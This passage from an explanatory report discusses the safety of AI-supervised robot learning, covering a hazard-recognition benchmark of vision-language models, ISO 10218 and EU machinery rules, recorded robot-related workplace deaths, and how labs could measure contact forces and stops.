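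GPT-6 Astra was also better at recognising dangers than at dealing with them. On tasks that needed a precaution, it often identified the risk and chose the right type of response, but in 27.1% of those cases the action or precautions it proposed were inadequate. An AI supervisor with this weakness might correctly warn that a blade is pointing towards someone but then move it unsafely.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on sequences fell from 57.4% to 43.1% when it was given only the latest image, without the earlier ones. AGPS also gives its model only the latest image. A single image of a plug at the socket can't show whether the robot has just arrived or has been pressing for five seconds.

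Cui and colleagues used AI-generated scenes because staging real accidents would be dangerous. The test therefore includes no contact forces, and no robot carried out the proposed actions. Some answers were also easy to guess from the written instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% on single images and 32.3% without them, so it is probably worse at spotting hazards by sight than the main score suggests.

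### What safety standards and machinery law require

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It requires protection for anyone who could reach the robot, such as a fence, a sensor that stops the arm, or limits on speed and contact force. The standard does not generally require anyone to watch the robot while it runs automatically.

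The rules are stricter when someone works inside the protected area to program or teach the robot. The arm normally must not move faster than 25 centimetres per second, and the person holds an enabling switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

"Teaching" here means that a person programs the robot's movements. A robot practising with its own policy is closer to automatic operation, even if a person sometimes corrects it, so a laboratory can't rely on the operator's presence alone for protection. If someone enters to reset the scene, either the arm has to be safely stopped or the whole set-up has to be safe for contact with people.

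The guidance on contact sets limits for each part of the body, including about 140 newtons for a sustained squeeze on the hand and 65 newtons on the face. The 100-newton push in the AGPS example would be well above the limit for a face but below the force limit for a hand, although a sharp tool could still exceed the separate limit on pressure. Because these limits are meant to protect people, a force far below them can still break a connector.

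In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive in January 2027. Under the new regulation, machines whose behaviour changes through learning must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. The regulation does not require a person to stand beside a fixed robot arm.

The regulation also sets stricter rules for learned systems that perform a safety function, which would not normally include a model that suggests where to move a plug. If a model determines whether the arm stops for a bystander, the stricter rules would probably apply, and its manufacturer would then need an outside body to assess it.

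Many experiments may fall outside these product rules, which exempt machinery specially designed for research and temporary laboratory use. Employers still have a general duty to protect their staff. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots, so employers have to follow its general rules on hazards, machine guards and disconnecting power before maintenance.

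### Has anyone been hurt?

The papers on AGPS, AutoSERL, UniIntervene++ and ENPIRE report no injuries or broken equipment. This is weak evidence of safety because they also don't count collisions, emergency stops or replaced parts. The experiments used a few robot arms to handle light objects, and a laboratory might not report minor damage such as a bent connector.

Robot reinforcement learning can certainly cause damage without an AI supervisor, as the small walking robot's replaced motors show.

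Ordinary industrial robots have also killed people. Larry Layne's study of US workplace deaths from 1992 to 2017 found 41 that involved robots. In most of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Those robots were generally much larger than the arms in these experiments, but a manual reset creates a similar situation, because a person enters the robot's space to fix something and the robot could start to move.

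Researchers could measure the risk with little extra work. Most of these robots already record contact forces, so a paper could report the highest force in each training run, along with the number of automatic stops, human stops and replaced parts.
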